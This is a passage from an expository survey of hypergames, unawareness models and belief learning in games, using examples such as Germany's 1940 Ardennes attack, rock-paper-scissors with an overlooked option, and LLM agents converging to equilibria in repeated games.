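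A player sometimes does better by revealing an option that the other player has overlooked. In one of Leclerc and Chaib-draa's examples, a player notices an action that her partner has missed and that would be better for both of them. She gets her second-best outcome if he keeps to the actions he knows, and her best if she tells him about the one he missed. Ann and the German commanders gained by keeping quiet only because they gained whatever their opponents lost.

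### Why surprise is hard to describe

Kovach and colleagues say that a strategic surprise occurs when a game contains an outcome that a player does not know about. A strong equilibrium cannot describe such an outcome, because it must be an equilibrium in every player's game, and so every player's game must contain it. The French table has no cell for an attack through the Ardennes, and Bob's has none for Scissors. The level-1 version of rock-paper-scissors has no strong equilibrium. The only candidate is both playing Paper, but in Ann's game she would then switch to Scissors.

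Moving to a level-2 hypergame does not help, because Trencsenyi and colleagues require its outcome to be an equilibrium in every game that each player attributes to each player. This adds conditions at every level, so a player who correctly recognizes an opponent's mistake cannot use that knowledge in equilibrium. Strong equilibrium suits situations like the Finnish couple's, where people are wrong about each other and see nothing that makes them doubt their beliefs.

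Weak equilibrium allows surprise, but also outcomes that nobody has reason to expect. In the couple's second hypergame, the husband was romantic and the wife was not, though neither thought those two choices went together. Something similar can happen even when Row and Column both see the base game correctly. Cooperating is part of one equilibrium and defecting is part of the other, so Row cooperating while Column defects meets the definition of a weak equilibrium. Row gets 0, and would have defected if it had expected Column to defect.

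People who see the same game do sometimes expect different equilibria and fail to coordinate. But weak equilibrium only shows that the mismatch is possible, not whether it is likely or whether misperception is to blame. The problem does not arise when each subjective game has exactly one equilibrium, as in the French case, because each player then has only one action to choose or one mix of actions to draw from.

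To handle surprise, Fraser and Hipel adopted the convention that an outcome is stable for any player who does not know it exists, since that player cannot plan to leave it. The Ardennes attack is then stable for France, which does not see it, and for Germany, which gets its best result. This produces the historical outcome, but "stable" is an odd word for a position that France would have wanted to leave as soon as it understood what was happening.

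In work that Kovach and colleagues review, a weak equilibrium is stable if it is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so that no player would want to deviate alone after learning the true game. Joint defection by Row and Column is stable, but the Ardennes outcome is not, because France would rather counter-attack if it knew the true game.

### Planning for an opponent you may have misread

In the models so far, a player is sure how the opponent sees the game. Vane, who developed hypergames for military planning, let the player be unsure. His hypergame normal form is a table from one player's point of view. It contains the full game, several ways the opponent might play, and the probability the player assigns to each. An opponent who has overlooked an action plays it with probability zero, but the action stays in the table.

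In a rock-paper-scissors example from Trencsenyi and colleagues, the planner thinks the opponent may play the equilibrium mix, play like the people in a large set of online games, or be unable to play Scissors.

| How the opponent may play | Probability | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Like people online | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
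| No Scissors | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.415** | **0.420** | **0.165** |

The bottom row is the planner's overall forecast. Paper beats Rock and loses to Scissors, so it earns 0.415 − 0.165, or about 0.249 on average. Scissors earns about 0.005 and Rock about −0.254. The equilibrium mix always earns 0.

Paper is therefore the best choice if the forecast is right. But a player who always plays Paper gets −1 from an opponent who sees it coming. Vane's hypergame expected utility takes this risk into account. For a plan s,

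HEU(s) = (1 − g) × EU(s) + g × W(s),

where EU(s) is the plan's average payoff under the forecast, W(s) is its worst average payoff against anything the opponent could do, and g is what Vane calls the fear of being outguessed. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the worst case is an opponent who knows the plan and responds as well as possible. So g works like the probability of meeting such an opponent.

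For Paper, the formula gives

0.249 × (1 − g) − g = 0.249 − 1.249g,

which is above zero only while g is below about 0.2. The equilibrium mix gets 0 from any opponent, so it is worth 0 whatever g is. A planner who sees more than a 20% chance of being outguessed should therefore give up Paper and mix evenly.

Vane also considered plans between these extremes, such as playing the equilibrium of the smaller game that the opponent seems to be in. If the opponent cannot play Scissors and both players know it, that means playing Paper two-thirds of the time and Scissors one-third, as when the rule binds Bob.

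| Plan | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Paper | 0.249 | 0.124 | −0.0005 | −0.125 |
| Paper 2/3, Scissors 1/3 | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.001 | −0.082 |
| Equilibrium mix of the full game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The compromise is best only when g is between about 0.196 and 0.201. This agrees with the general pattern Kovach and colleagues describe. When the fear is low, the best response to the forecast is the best plan. As the fear grows, the smaller game's equilibrium becomes best over a short range, and then the full game's equilibrium becomes best. They add that Vane's remaining plan, a blend of the two equilibria, is never best.

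The same calculation applies to Germany's decision if we once more treat the ranks as payoffs. The worst result of an attack through the Ardennes is 2, and the worst in the north is 3. If Germany gives probability p to France reinforcing the north, the Ardennes attack has the higher hypergame expected utility when

p × (1 − g) > 1/3.

If Germany is certain of its intelligence, it should attack through the Ardennes unless it sees at least a two-thirds chance of being outguessed. If it is only half sure, a one-third chance makes attacking in the north at least as good.

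Vane's method advises one player and does not predict what both will do. The advice depends on how the planner fills in the opponent's row, and in the rock-paper-scissors table this matters more than g. In that table, an opponent without Scissors plays Rock and Paper equally often. But Bob, who has never thought of Scissors, always plays Paper. If we put Bob in that row and leave the rest of the table unchanged, the forecast becomes about 16% Rock, 67% Paper and 17% Scissors. Paper now earns almost exactly 0, while Scissors earns about 0.505 and stays ahead of the equilibrium mix until g reaches about a third. The planner is as sure as before that the opponent will not play Scissors, but should now play Scissors instead of Paper, because an opponent who has never thought of Scissors plays differently from one who merely can't use it.

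## What can a hypergame express that a Bayesian game cannot?

Harsanyi handled an unavailable action by leaving it in the game with a payoff so bad that nobody would choose it. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) uses this device to turn any level-1 hypergame into a Bayesian game. The translation works well when players are wrong about each other's payoffs, but less well when a player has never thought of an option.

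### Turning a hypergame into a Bayesian game

Sasaki and Kijima first make all the players' tables the same size. If one player doesn't know that another is involved, they add the missing player to the first player's table with a single action, "non-participation". If a table lacks an action that appears in another, they add it, with a payoff of minus infinity for whoever takes it and a fixed payoff c for everyone else. Nobody would choose an action worth minus infinity, so these additions leave the equilibria of each player's game unchanged.

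The tables now differ only in their payoffs, so each player gets two types, one that sees Row's game and one that sees Column's. Each type is certain that the other player sees the same game as it does. But the actual Row sees Row's game and the actual Column sees Column's, so each gives the other's actual type probability zero. Any common prior that fits these beliefs must therefore give the actual pair of types probability zero.

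The weak equilibria of the hypergame match the Bayesian equilibria of the translated game. All the types that see Row's game believe they are playing one another, so in a Bayesian equilibrium their actions form a Nash equilibrium of Row's game. The types that see Column's game likewise play a Nash equilibrium of Column's game. So each actual player takes an action from an equilibrium of their own game, as in a weak equilibrium.

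*Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) extends the translation to players who know that others may see a different game. The translation then needs a type for what I see, another for what I think you see, another for what I think you think I see, and so on without end. The Bayesian equilibria now match a version of rationalisability. An action is rationalisable in this sense if it is a best response to what the player expects the others to do, each of those expected actions is a best response in the game the player thinks that other person sees, and so on.

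The translation can also create new equilibria. Sasaki and Kijima consider a kind of equilibrium in which each player's action is a best response, by that player's own table, to what the others actually do. Suppose Ann plays Scissors in rock-paper-scissors against Bob, who has never thought of Scissors and plays Paper. Bob's original table has no cell for this outcome, so it can't be an equilibrium of this kind. In the translated table, Bob gets c whether he plays Rock or Paper. Paper therefore counts as a best response to Scissors, and the outcome becomes an equilibrium, although Bob has lost and would have won with Rock. In one of Sasaki and Kijima's own examples, the translation adds an equilibrium in which each player takes an action that the other's table lacks. The Bayesian version of that example has 48 equilibria, compared with two in the hypergame, mostly because types that no player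 actually has can take any action.

### Are hypergames only another notation?

When players are wrong only about payoffs, hypergames are nearly Bayesian games in another notation. Sasaki and Kijima agree that Bayesian games can represent any situation a hypergame can, but give three reasons for keeping hypergames.

One practical advantage of hypergames is that they take less work to analyze than Bayesian games. If a player believes that everyone shares her view, the analyst can solve one payoff table instead of checking the best responses of infinitely many types. This doesn't make hypergames more expressive.

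Bayesian equilibrium can capture strong equilibrium in a level-1 hypergame as long as everyone knows who is playing, although Sasaki and Kijima also say that existing solutions for Bayesian games can't. A strong equilibrium is then a Bayesian equilibrium in which all of a player's types choose the same action. The types that see Row's game therefore produce the same outcome as the types that see Column's game, so that outcome must be an equilibrium of both games.

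Sasaki and Kijima's remaining reason is that a Bayesian game requires every player to be aware of all the types, and so of every action. This describes Bob poorly. But a hypergame doesn't describe his unawareness either because, as they also note, it treats an action a player has overlooked the same as one the player has dismissed.

Bayesian games can express doubts that these hypergames cannot. A type can be 60% sure that its opponent is an exploiter, whereas every type in a translated hypergame is certain of what it faces.

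### Why unawareness is not probability zero

Suppose Bob has heard of Scissors but is certain that Ann won't play it. He can bet against it and plan what to do if he is wrong. If he has never thought of Scissors, he can do neither. Giving probability zero to "Ann plays Scissors" also means giving probability one to "Ann does not play Scissors", and an unaware Bob assigns no probability to either. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as the difference between lacking information and lacking a conception.

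The Bob in the translated game thinks that Scissors would ruin whoever plays it. He chooses Paper, as the unaware Bob does, but the two may react differently if Ann plays Scissors. The translated Bob may conclude that she made a mistake, while the unaware Bob has discovered a new move and may see at once that it was a good one. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the translated Bob should now believe, because he had given Ann's move probability zero. Game theorists can specify what a player would believe after such an event, but only if the player has conceived of it.

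### The impossibility result

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each completely describing one way the world could be. An event is the set of states in which something is true, and a person knows an event if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini asked in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) whether such a model can represent unawareness. Their example is a man who is having a house built and never imagines that city regulations could forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that they will forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

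They proposed three axioms:

- **Plausibility:** if you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it.
- **KU introspection:** you never know that you are unaware of a specific thing.
- **AU introspection:** if you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

The axioms allow you to know that there is something you are unaware of, as long as you don't know what it is. Standard models add necessitation, meaning you know everything that is true in all states. Together with the three axioms, this implies that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

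To see why, suppose the man is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is unaware of his own unawareness. By plausibility, he therefore does not know that he doesn't know he is unaware. But KU introspection says that there is no state in which he knows he is unaware. "He doesn't know he is unaware" is then true in every state, so by necessitation he does know it, which is a contradiction. In symbols, let K(E) be the states in which he knows E, U(E) the states in which he is unaware of E, ¬ "not", and Ω the set of all states. Then

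U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

A story about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson shows how an attempt to get around this fails. The dog barks at human intruders and the cat howls at canine ones. One night Watson hears neither, but he doesn't realise that this means nobody came, so he still thinks there might be a human intruder, a canine intruder or none. He doesn't know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks there might be one, in which case he would know from the barking. He therefore seems to be unaware of a human intruder. But the model has only one state in which he is unaware of a human intruder, the state in which nobody came, and he is aware of that possibility. So he is aware of his own unawareness, which violates AU introspection.

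Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that someone who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so the proof should not assume it. He proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. Dekel and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Their second theorem replaces necessitation with the weaker assumption that if you are aware of a claim, you know obvious truths about it, such as that the claim implies itself. Even then, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the 1998 paper proved its claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may be inadequate for only one of them.

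Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If the man has never thought of the regulations, statements about them should be neither true nor false in the states he has in mind.

### State spaces with more and less detail

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single set of states with several, ordered by how much each can describe. Schipper illustrates the model with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower the value by $20, and a buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the event the other has in mind, and each knows that the other is unaware of theirs.

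The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. Two spaces with two states each lie below it. The states in one specify only whether there is a lawsuit, and the states in the other specify only whether there is an innovation. The bottom space has a single state that specifies neither. Each state has a less detailed copy in every space below its own, so "lawsuit and no innovation" becomes "lawsuit" in the lawsuit-only space.

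Whatever the true state is, the owner considers only the two states in the lawsuit space possible. He is unaware of the innovation because this space cannot describe it, and he is unsure about the lawsuit because he considers both states possible. In either state, the buyer considers only the single state at the bottom possible, so the owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. The buyer's view of the owner works the same way, starting from the innovation space.

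This avoids the impossibility result because the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is no longer true in every state. It is true only in the spaces that include the innovation and is neither true nor false in the others, so necessitation no longer implies that the owner knows it. According to Heifetz and colleagues, their model satisfies every requirement for unawareness proposed in earlier work, along with strong properties of knowledge.

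At $100 a share, the owner has a reason to sell and the buyer has a reason to buy. Each thinks the other values the firm at exactly $100 a share, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade at that price.

### Games with several trees

To apply these ideas to games, researchers use several game trees, which are diagrams of who can move when and what each player can do. The smaller trees leave out some of the moves. Schipper compares the main versions of this approach using an example from the economist Feinberg. A baker has to deliver pastries to a café on Monday or pay a penalty. On Monday morning the café owner notices roadwork that will delay the baker, and he can call her to arrange a later delivery. He thinks she is unaware of the roadwork. But one of her employees, whom he has never heard of, noticed it on Sunday and can email her.

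The largest tree contains all of this. The café owner's tree has the roadwork and the call but no employee. If nobody tells the baker about the roadwork, her tree doesn't include it.

Feinberg describes awareness with views. At each point where a player moves, the model specifies the tree she sees, the trees she thinks the others see, the trees she thinks they think others see, and so on. This covers every level, but it requires infinitely many copies of the three trees.

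Halpern and Rêgo need only the three trees. They turn each into an "augmented game", which also records what the players are aware of. For every point in every tree, a single rule gives the tree that the player has in mind and where she thinks she is in it. We can apply this rule repeatedly to find out what the employee thinks the café owner thinks the baker sees. The employee has the largest tree in mind. Applying the rule at the café owner's position in that tree gives his smaller tree, and applying it at the baker's position in the smaller tree gives the tree without roadwork.

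Game theorists normally read an information set as the points a player thinks she might be at. Schipper objects that this reading fails in Feinberg's and in Halpern and Rêgo's models. In their models, the baker's information set in the largest tree includes points that come after roadwork, even when she has never thought of roadwork. In a 2013 model by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, her information set lies in the smaller tree, so it contains only points she considers possible.

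The models also use different solution concepts. Halpern and Rêgo extend Nash equilibrium to games with unawareness. Schipper doubts that equilibrium makes sense in these games in general, because players usually learn each other's strategies from experience, and a player can't have learned how often an opponent uses a move that the player has never thought of. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper instead use a form of rationalisability in which a surprised player looks for a good reason behind the opponent's move before dismissing it as a mistake.

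Perea's common belief in rationality under unawareness is simpler and applies to games in which everyone moves once. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2021) also groups it with the rationalisability approaches. Players have beliefs about what the others will choose and about which choices the others are aware of. The analyst eliminates choices as in ordinary rationalisability, but separately for each view of the game. A player can expect others to make only those choices that remain in the views the player attributes to them.

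### The French player again

Perea's method gives the same answer for 1940 as the level-2 hypergame. If Germany is sure that France sees only the smaller game, it expects France to reinforce the north, and the method leaves Germany only the Ardennes attack. If Germany thinks France sees the whole game, the method also allows an attack in the north, because France might be ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes.

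The tree models also describe what happens after the attack. In an example from Schipper's 2021 paper, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She thinks the agent has two options, which makes delegating look better, so she delegates. But the agent has a third option, which gives him 10 and her nothing, and he takes it. Her information set is in a small tree when she delegates and in the full tree once she has seen what he did.

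We can put France in the manager's position. When France deploys its army, its information set lies in a tree with two German attacks. After the Germans come through the Ardennes, its information set lies in a larger tree that contains this attack and any French replies to it, such as a counter-attack, so France has a definite choice to make. In the two-table hypergame, the French table has no cell for what has happened, so the analysis ends there. With the larger tree, France can also ask why a rational Germany would have taken this route. Germany probably expected the French army to be in the north, and knowing this may help France predict the next German move.

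Schipper quotes the economist Shackle, who complained in 1972 that game theory leaves surprise out of war because it assumes that players know everything that can happen. The tree models let players be surprised, but the analyst still has to write down the full tree in advance, including the replies and payoffs that France will discover.

The tree models also require the analyst to decide what kind of mistake France made. If the French had never thought of an attack through the Ardennes, they belong in the small tree. If they had thought of it and dismissed it, they belong in the full tree from the start, with a false belief that the attack would fail. The second description fits better, since the French had ruled such an attack out. The best-known hypergame with a missing option is therefore probably not a case of unawareness, and a Bayesian game with a wrong belief about the terrain could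 describe the French just as well. The distinction still matters, because only a player who has thought of an option can prepare for having wrongly dismissed it.

A commander may also suspect that he has missed an option without knowing what it is. In 2013, Halpern and Rêgo revised one of their logics so that it can describe someone who is unsure whether they have thought of everything. That logic covers knowledge and awareness but not moves and payoffs. In 2021, Schipper outlined how to add such suspicions to the tree models.

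Sasaki and colleagues call games with unawareness "essentially equivalent" to hypergames, but each can express things that the other cannot. *Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper 2017) forms the smaller trees that less aware players see only by removing moves from the full tree, so a player cannot count on an action that doesn't exist, as a player in a hypergame easily can. The remaining outcomes also keep their payoffs, so a player can be mistaken about payoffs only by having a wrong belief about a chance move that determines them.

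| | Bayesian games | Hypergames | Unawareness models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong payoffs** | Yes, as beliefs about types | Yes, in each player's table | Only through beliefs about a chance move |
| **Missing options** | Only as options with terrible payoffs | Yes, whether dismissed or never thought of | Yes, and distinct from dismissed options |
| **Nested beliefs** | Every level, with probabilities | As many levels as the analyst writes, usually held with certainty | Every level, by following players' views from tree to tree |
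| **Surprise** | An event of probability zero that is already in the model | Possible, but what follows is undefined | Possible, and the player gets a larger tree |
| **Solution concept** | Bayesian equilibrium or rationalisability | Weak or strong equilibrium, or rationalisability | Rationalisability, or equilibrium if views stay the same |

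## Do wrong beliefs correct themselves through play?

France learned that it had misjudged the Ardennes when the German army came through. Repeated play gives players many such chances to discover their mistakes, and it sometimes corrects wrong beliefs. But players can also keep a wrong belief forever, either because nothing they see contradicts it or because the right explanation never occurs to them.

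### Learning to predict an opponent

Kalai and Lehrer published the best-known optimistic result in 1993. In their model, players repeat a game, know their own payoffs, and start with beliefs about one another's strategies, which are full plans for what to do after every possible history of play. After each round, the players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and do what is best given those beliefs. The main condition is that nobody rules out anything that can actually happen. This holds, for example, if everyone gives at least a small probability to the others' true strategies, which economists call a "grain of truth". The players then learn to predict the course of play as accurately as we like, and their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

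Suppose Column alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row gives this plan a probability of 1% and gives the other 99% to the theory that Column tosses a fair coin each round. Each of Column's moves has a probability of one half under the coin theory and is certain under the alternating plan, so each round doubles the odds in favour of the plan. After 7 rounds Row thinks it slightly more likely than not that Column is alternating, and after 14 rounds Row is more than 99% sure. If Row had given the plan a probability of zero, no number of rounds would have changed Row's mind.

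The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also learning, and its true strategy includes how it learns. Kang (2026) summarises the debate about this condition in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Nachbar showed that players often cannot both meet the condition and respond perfectly after every history, including histories that never occur. Norman showed in 2022 that this conflict disappears in many games if players only have to predict and respond well along the path that play actually takes.

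Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that players learn to predict what the others will do. Row and Column can already predict each other's actions, and each still thinks the other is an exploiter.

### AI agents in repeated games

Kang applies this line of work to LLM agents with no special training in games. Such agents don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, because they generate their answers partly at random. Kang therefore assumes that an agent samples one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, according to the probability it currently gives each hypothesis, and then plays the best response to it.

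An agent that does this loses little once it is fairly sure of its opponent. If it gives its hypotheses the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the average loss by its own lights is at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

With two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.

Kang's convergence result for these agents needs three main assumptions. The game must meet a technical condition that rules out rock-paper-scissors and some other games. Each agent must have a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one. As play goes on, the agent must become sure of the true strategy, or at least of a group of strategies that all call for the same response. If the agents also carry out the plans they choose, then from some round onwards play stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.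 In such an equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

A similar result holds when agents do not know their own payoffs in advance and see only noisy private rewards, as long as the true payoffs are on another finite list. The agents never need to learn each other's payoffs. Agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it can also reach an equilibrium, but only of the single-round game. They cannot reach cooperation that depends on what a defector would lose later.

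Kang tested this with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that included a prisoner's dilemma and a market with hidden product quality. Kang ran each game 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time. One version of the agent chose its moves directly, with its reasoning switched off. A second predicted the opponent's next move before choosing. A third guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, simulated several replies, and used the best one.

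In rounds 190 to 200, all three versions were always in some equilibrium, except in the hidden-quality market, where the direct version never was. Kang also checked whether the agents followed a particular cooperative pattern. The version that guessed strategies followed it at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the other two never did. When the agents also had to learn their payoffs, the version that guessed strategies followed the pattern 73% to 79% of the time, and the others did at most 15% of the time.

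These experiments give little evidence about whether wrong beliefs get corrected. In the tests of cooperation, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect it from the other, so the agents started with roughly right beliefs. The list of possible payoffs also included the true ones. Kang shows that agents with good starting beliefs can carry out a long-term plan if they have a procedure for comparing plans.

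### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Kang points out that learners may keep disagreeing about histories that play never reaches. Such errors can lower players' payoffs. Suppose Row moves first and can start a joint project or stay out. If Row starts it, Column can help finish it or exploit Row's work. Row's payoff is listed first.

- Row stays out: 1, 1
- Row starts the project, and then
  - Column helps: 4, 4
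  - Column exploits: 0, 3

Column would help, because it gets 4 from helping and 3 from exploiting. But Row is sure that Column would exploit, so Row stays out and gets 1. Column therefore never moves, and Row never discovers its mistake.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine defined in 1993, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, players can be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise.

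With three players, these errors can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two partners each get 1 from continuing to work together. If either sues, a judge who doesn't know which of them sued awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. Each partner is sure that the judge would favour the other, so neither sues and the judge never rules. A partner will choose not to sue only if she believes her chance of winning is at most one third. The partners' actual chances add up to one, so at least one of them must be wrong about the judge, which a Nash equilibrium rules out.

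A little doubt can be enough to break such an equilibrium if the player is patient. Suppose Row thinks there is a 5% chance that Column would help, and that Column would do the same every time. Row can start the project once to find out. If Column exploits, Row loses 1 compared with staying out. If Column helps, Row gains 3 in that round and in every later one. With n rounds left, the trial is worth making if

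0.05 × 3n > 0.95 × 1,

which is true when there are at least seven rounds. A Row that is certain, or that cares only about the present round, never tries.

### The least bad of several wrong models

People can also keep wrong beliefs that the evidence does contradict. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016 for players who consider only wrong explanations. A Bayesian in that position usually ends up believing the explanation that fits the data best, a result that goes back to the statistician Berk in the 1960s. But in a game, the data depend on how people play, which in turn depends on which explanation they believe.

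Let Q(y | a) be the true probability that player i observes y after choosing action a, given how the others play, and let Q_θ(y | a) be the probability according to model θ. Let σ be the players' strategies, with σ_i(a) the probability that player i chooses a. The model's misfit is

K_i(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ_i(a) Σ_y Q(y | a) ln( Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a) ).

It is zero if the model is right about everything the player sees, and larger the worse the model predicts. The strategies form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief about its models such that

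- the belief gives positive probability only to models with the smallest misfit, and
- the player's strategy is best given that belief.

For example, two partners share a series of projects. A success adds 4 to each partner's payoff, and working subtracts 1 from the payoff of the partner who does it. Neither can see whether the other works, only whether the project succeeds. Both think the projects are easier than they are.

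| | True chance if partner works | True chance if partner shirks | Believed chance if partner works | Believed chance if partner shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I work** | 60% | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| **I shirk** | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The partners are right about how much their own work adds. If the other partner works, a partner's own work adds 30 percentage points, worth 1.2, which is more than the cost of 1. If the other shirks, it adds 20 points, worth only 0.8. Both working is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the true game, with an average payoff of 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4 each.

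Now suppose that both do work, and 60% of the projects succeed. Each partner has two models, "my partner works", which predicts 90%, and "my partner shirks", which predicts 50%. Their misfits are

- works: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311
- shirks: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020.

Each concludes that the other is shirking and stops working, so the success rate falls to 10%. A partner who believes the other shirks now expects a rate of 30%, and one who believes the other works expects 60%. The first belief still fits better, with a misfit of 0.116 against 0.551. The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is for neither partner to work, which gives each a payoff of 0.4. Each is now right that the other shirks, but only because both believed it and stopped working.

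The partners expect 30% of their projects to succeed but see only 10% succeed, so this is not a self-confirming equilibrium. A Bayesian doesn't react to that gap, since Bayes' rule only compares the models already under consideration. Real partners might well start to wonder whether the projects were harder than they thought. Berk-Nash equilibrium therefore describes people best when they take their general view of the situation for granted. If the true model is among those a player considers, that model's misfit is zero, and the player ends up with beliefs that match whatever it sees, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

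### Correcting one payoff at a time

In *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2024), each player has a payoff table that may be wrong. Players never doubt their tables, and they don't use probabilities to weigh explanations. Each plays its part in an equilibrium of its own table, as in the weak hypergame equilibrium described earlier. All players then learn everyone's true payoffs for the outcome they reached and copy them into their tables. They repeat this until they learn nothing new.

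In the paper's main example, two players, here called Dana and Emil, can each yield or push. Dana's action and payoff come first.

| Outcome | True payoffs | Dana's table | Emil's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yield, yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Yield, push** | 2, 7 | 0, 3 | 2, −2 |
| **Push, yield** | 7, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Push, push** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Dana's table is a prisoner's dilemma, so she pushes. Emil's table has only a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which he chooses each action half the time. What happens next depends on which action he chooses.

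1. If Emil yields, both learn that this outcome pays 7 and 2. After the correction, the only equilibrium in either table is that Dana pushes and Emil yields. They do the same again, get the payoffs they expect, and stop learning.
2. If Emil pushes, both learn that this outcome pays 1 and 1. Dana already thought so. Emil didn't, and in his corrected table he yields with probability one third. On average it takes three more rounds before he yields. Both then learn the 7 and the 2, and the process ends as in the first case.

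Either way, they finish in an equilibrium of the true game. Their combined payoff is 9, compared with an average of 5.5 in the first round. But neither has found out what happens when Dana yields, and Dana still thinks that yielding together pays each of them 2 when it pays 6. (The paper also compares total payoffs with the best possible total of 12, but the ratios it prints do not follow from these tables. The correct figure for the first round is 12/5.5, or about 2.2.)

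If there are finitely many outcomes, the process always ends, because each step in which the players learn something corrects their beliefs about at least one outcome. With infinitely many actions, it may go on forever. In one of the paper's examples, a player overestimates her payoff from every action by 1. Each action she tries yields less than she expected, and she keeps switching because the next one always looks better.

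Varsos and colleagues also study how hard it is to compute where the process ends. Finding one end point requires solving for Nash equilibria a moderate number of times, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing so even once. Finding all the end points may require doing so exponentially many times, because the process can branch whenever a player randomises or a table has several equilibria. On randomly generated games, their program found all the end points in under 0.2 seconds for two players with two actions each, about 24 minutes for two players with four actions each, and over an hour for four players with two actions each.

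The players in this model find out everyone's payoffs after each round, which real rivals seldom do, but they draw no conclusions from surprising moves. For example, Dana expected Emil to push, but when he yields she doesn't ask why. Even with this much information about payoffs, Row and Column learn nothing, because each is wrong only about outcomes in which it cooperates. They both defect and each gets 1, as both expected, so neither changes its beliefs.

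### Discovering new actions

Varsos and colleagues leave open what a player should do when someone uses an action that isn't in its table. Schipper addresses this with a discovery process. He uses "learning" for ruling out possibilities and "discovery" for adding ones the player had never thought of. The manager who delegated a job without knowing about the agent's third option discovers that option when the agent uses it, and the next time she does the job herself. Her original view of the game was, in Schipper's term, "self-destroying", because acting rationally on it led her to an experience that changed it.

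Schipper shows that from any finite game with unawareness, players who choose rationalisable strategies can reach a game in which they discover nothing more. That game has a self-confirming equilibrium, but the players may still see different games.

In his second example, the manager also has an action that the agent doesn't know about. She can use it only after the agent has taken one of his ordinary options, and it would then give both of them their best outcome. The agent prefers his third option, so he never takes the one that would reveal her action. After the first round she knows about his third option and stops delegating, and he never finds out about her action. She would gain by telling him, but she has no way to do so in the game.

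If the agent had irrationally chosen the ordinary option in the first round, he would have discovered the manager's action, and they could have settled on the outcome best for both. The manager would then never have found out about the agent's third option. Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round, so nobody in his model tries something just to see what happens.

### Updating perceptions in hypergames

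Hypergame theorists have asked how a player should revise its view of what another player wants. In the early 2010s, the engineers Gharesifard and Cortés proposed a method called swap learning. When Row sees Column change its action and so move play from one outcome to another, Row infers that Column prefers the new outcome. If Row had thought Column preferred the old one, Row swaps the two in its ranking of Column's preferences.

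Row's only mistake about Column is to reverse two of Column's payoffs, those for joint cooperation and for exploiting a cooperator. If Row were cooperating and saw Column switch from defecting to cooperating, Row would swap the two payoffs and have Column's preferences right. But Row never sees such a switch, because Row does not cooperate.

If Row infers Column's preference correctly, a swap always reduces the number of pairs of outcomes that Row has in the wrong order. But it can also undo something Row had already learned. Suppose Column's true ranking is a, b, c, and Row thinks it is b, c, a, having already learned that Column prefers b to c. When Row learns that Column prefers a to b, it swaps them and gets a, c, b, which puts c above b again. Gharesifard and Cortés proposed a modified version of the swap to keep a player's beliefs consistent.

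The inference is only safe if Row knows what Column believed when Column moved. Suppose Row cooperates, but Column expects Row to defect and so switches to defecting. Row would conclude that Column likes exploiting cooperators, when Column was only protecting itself.

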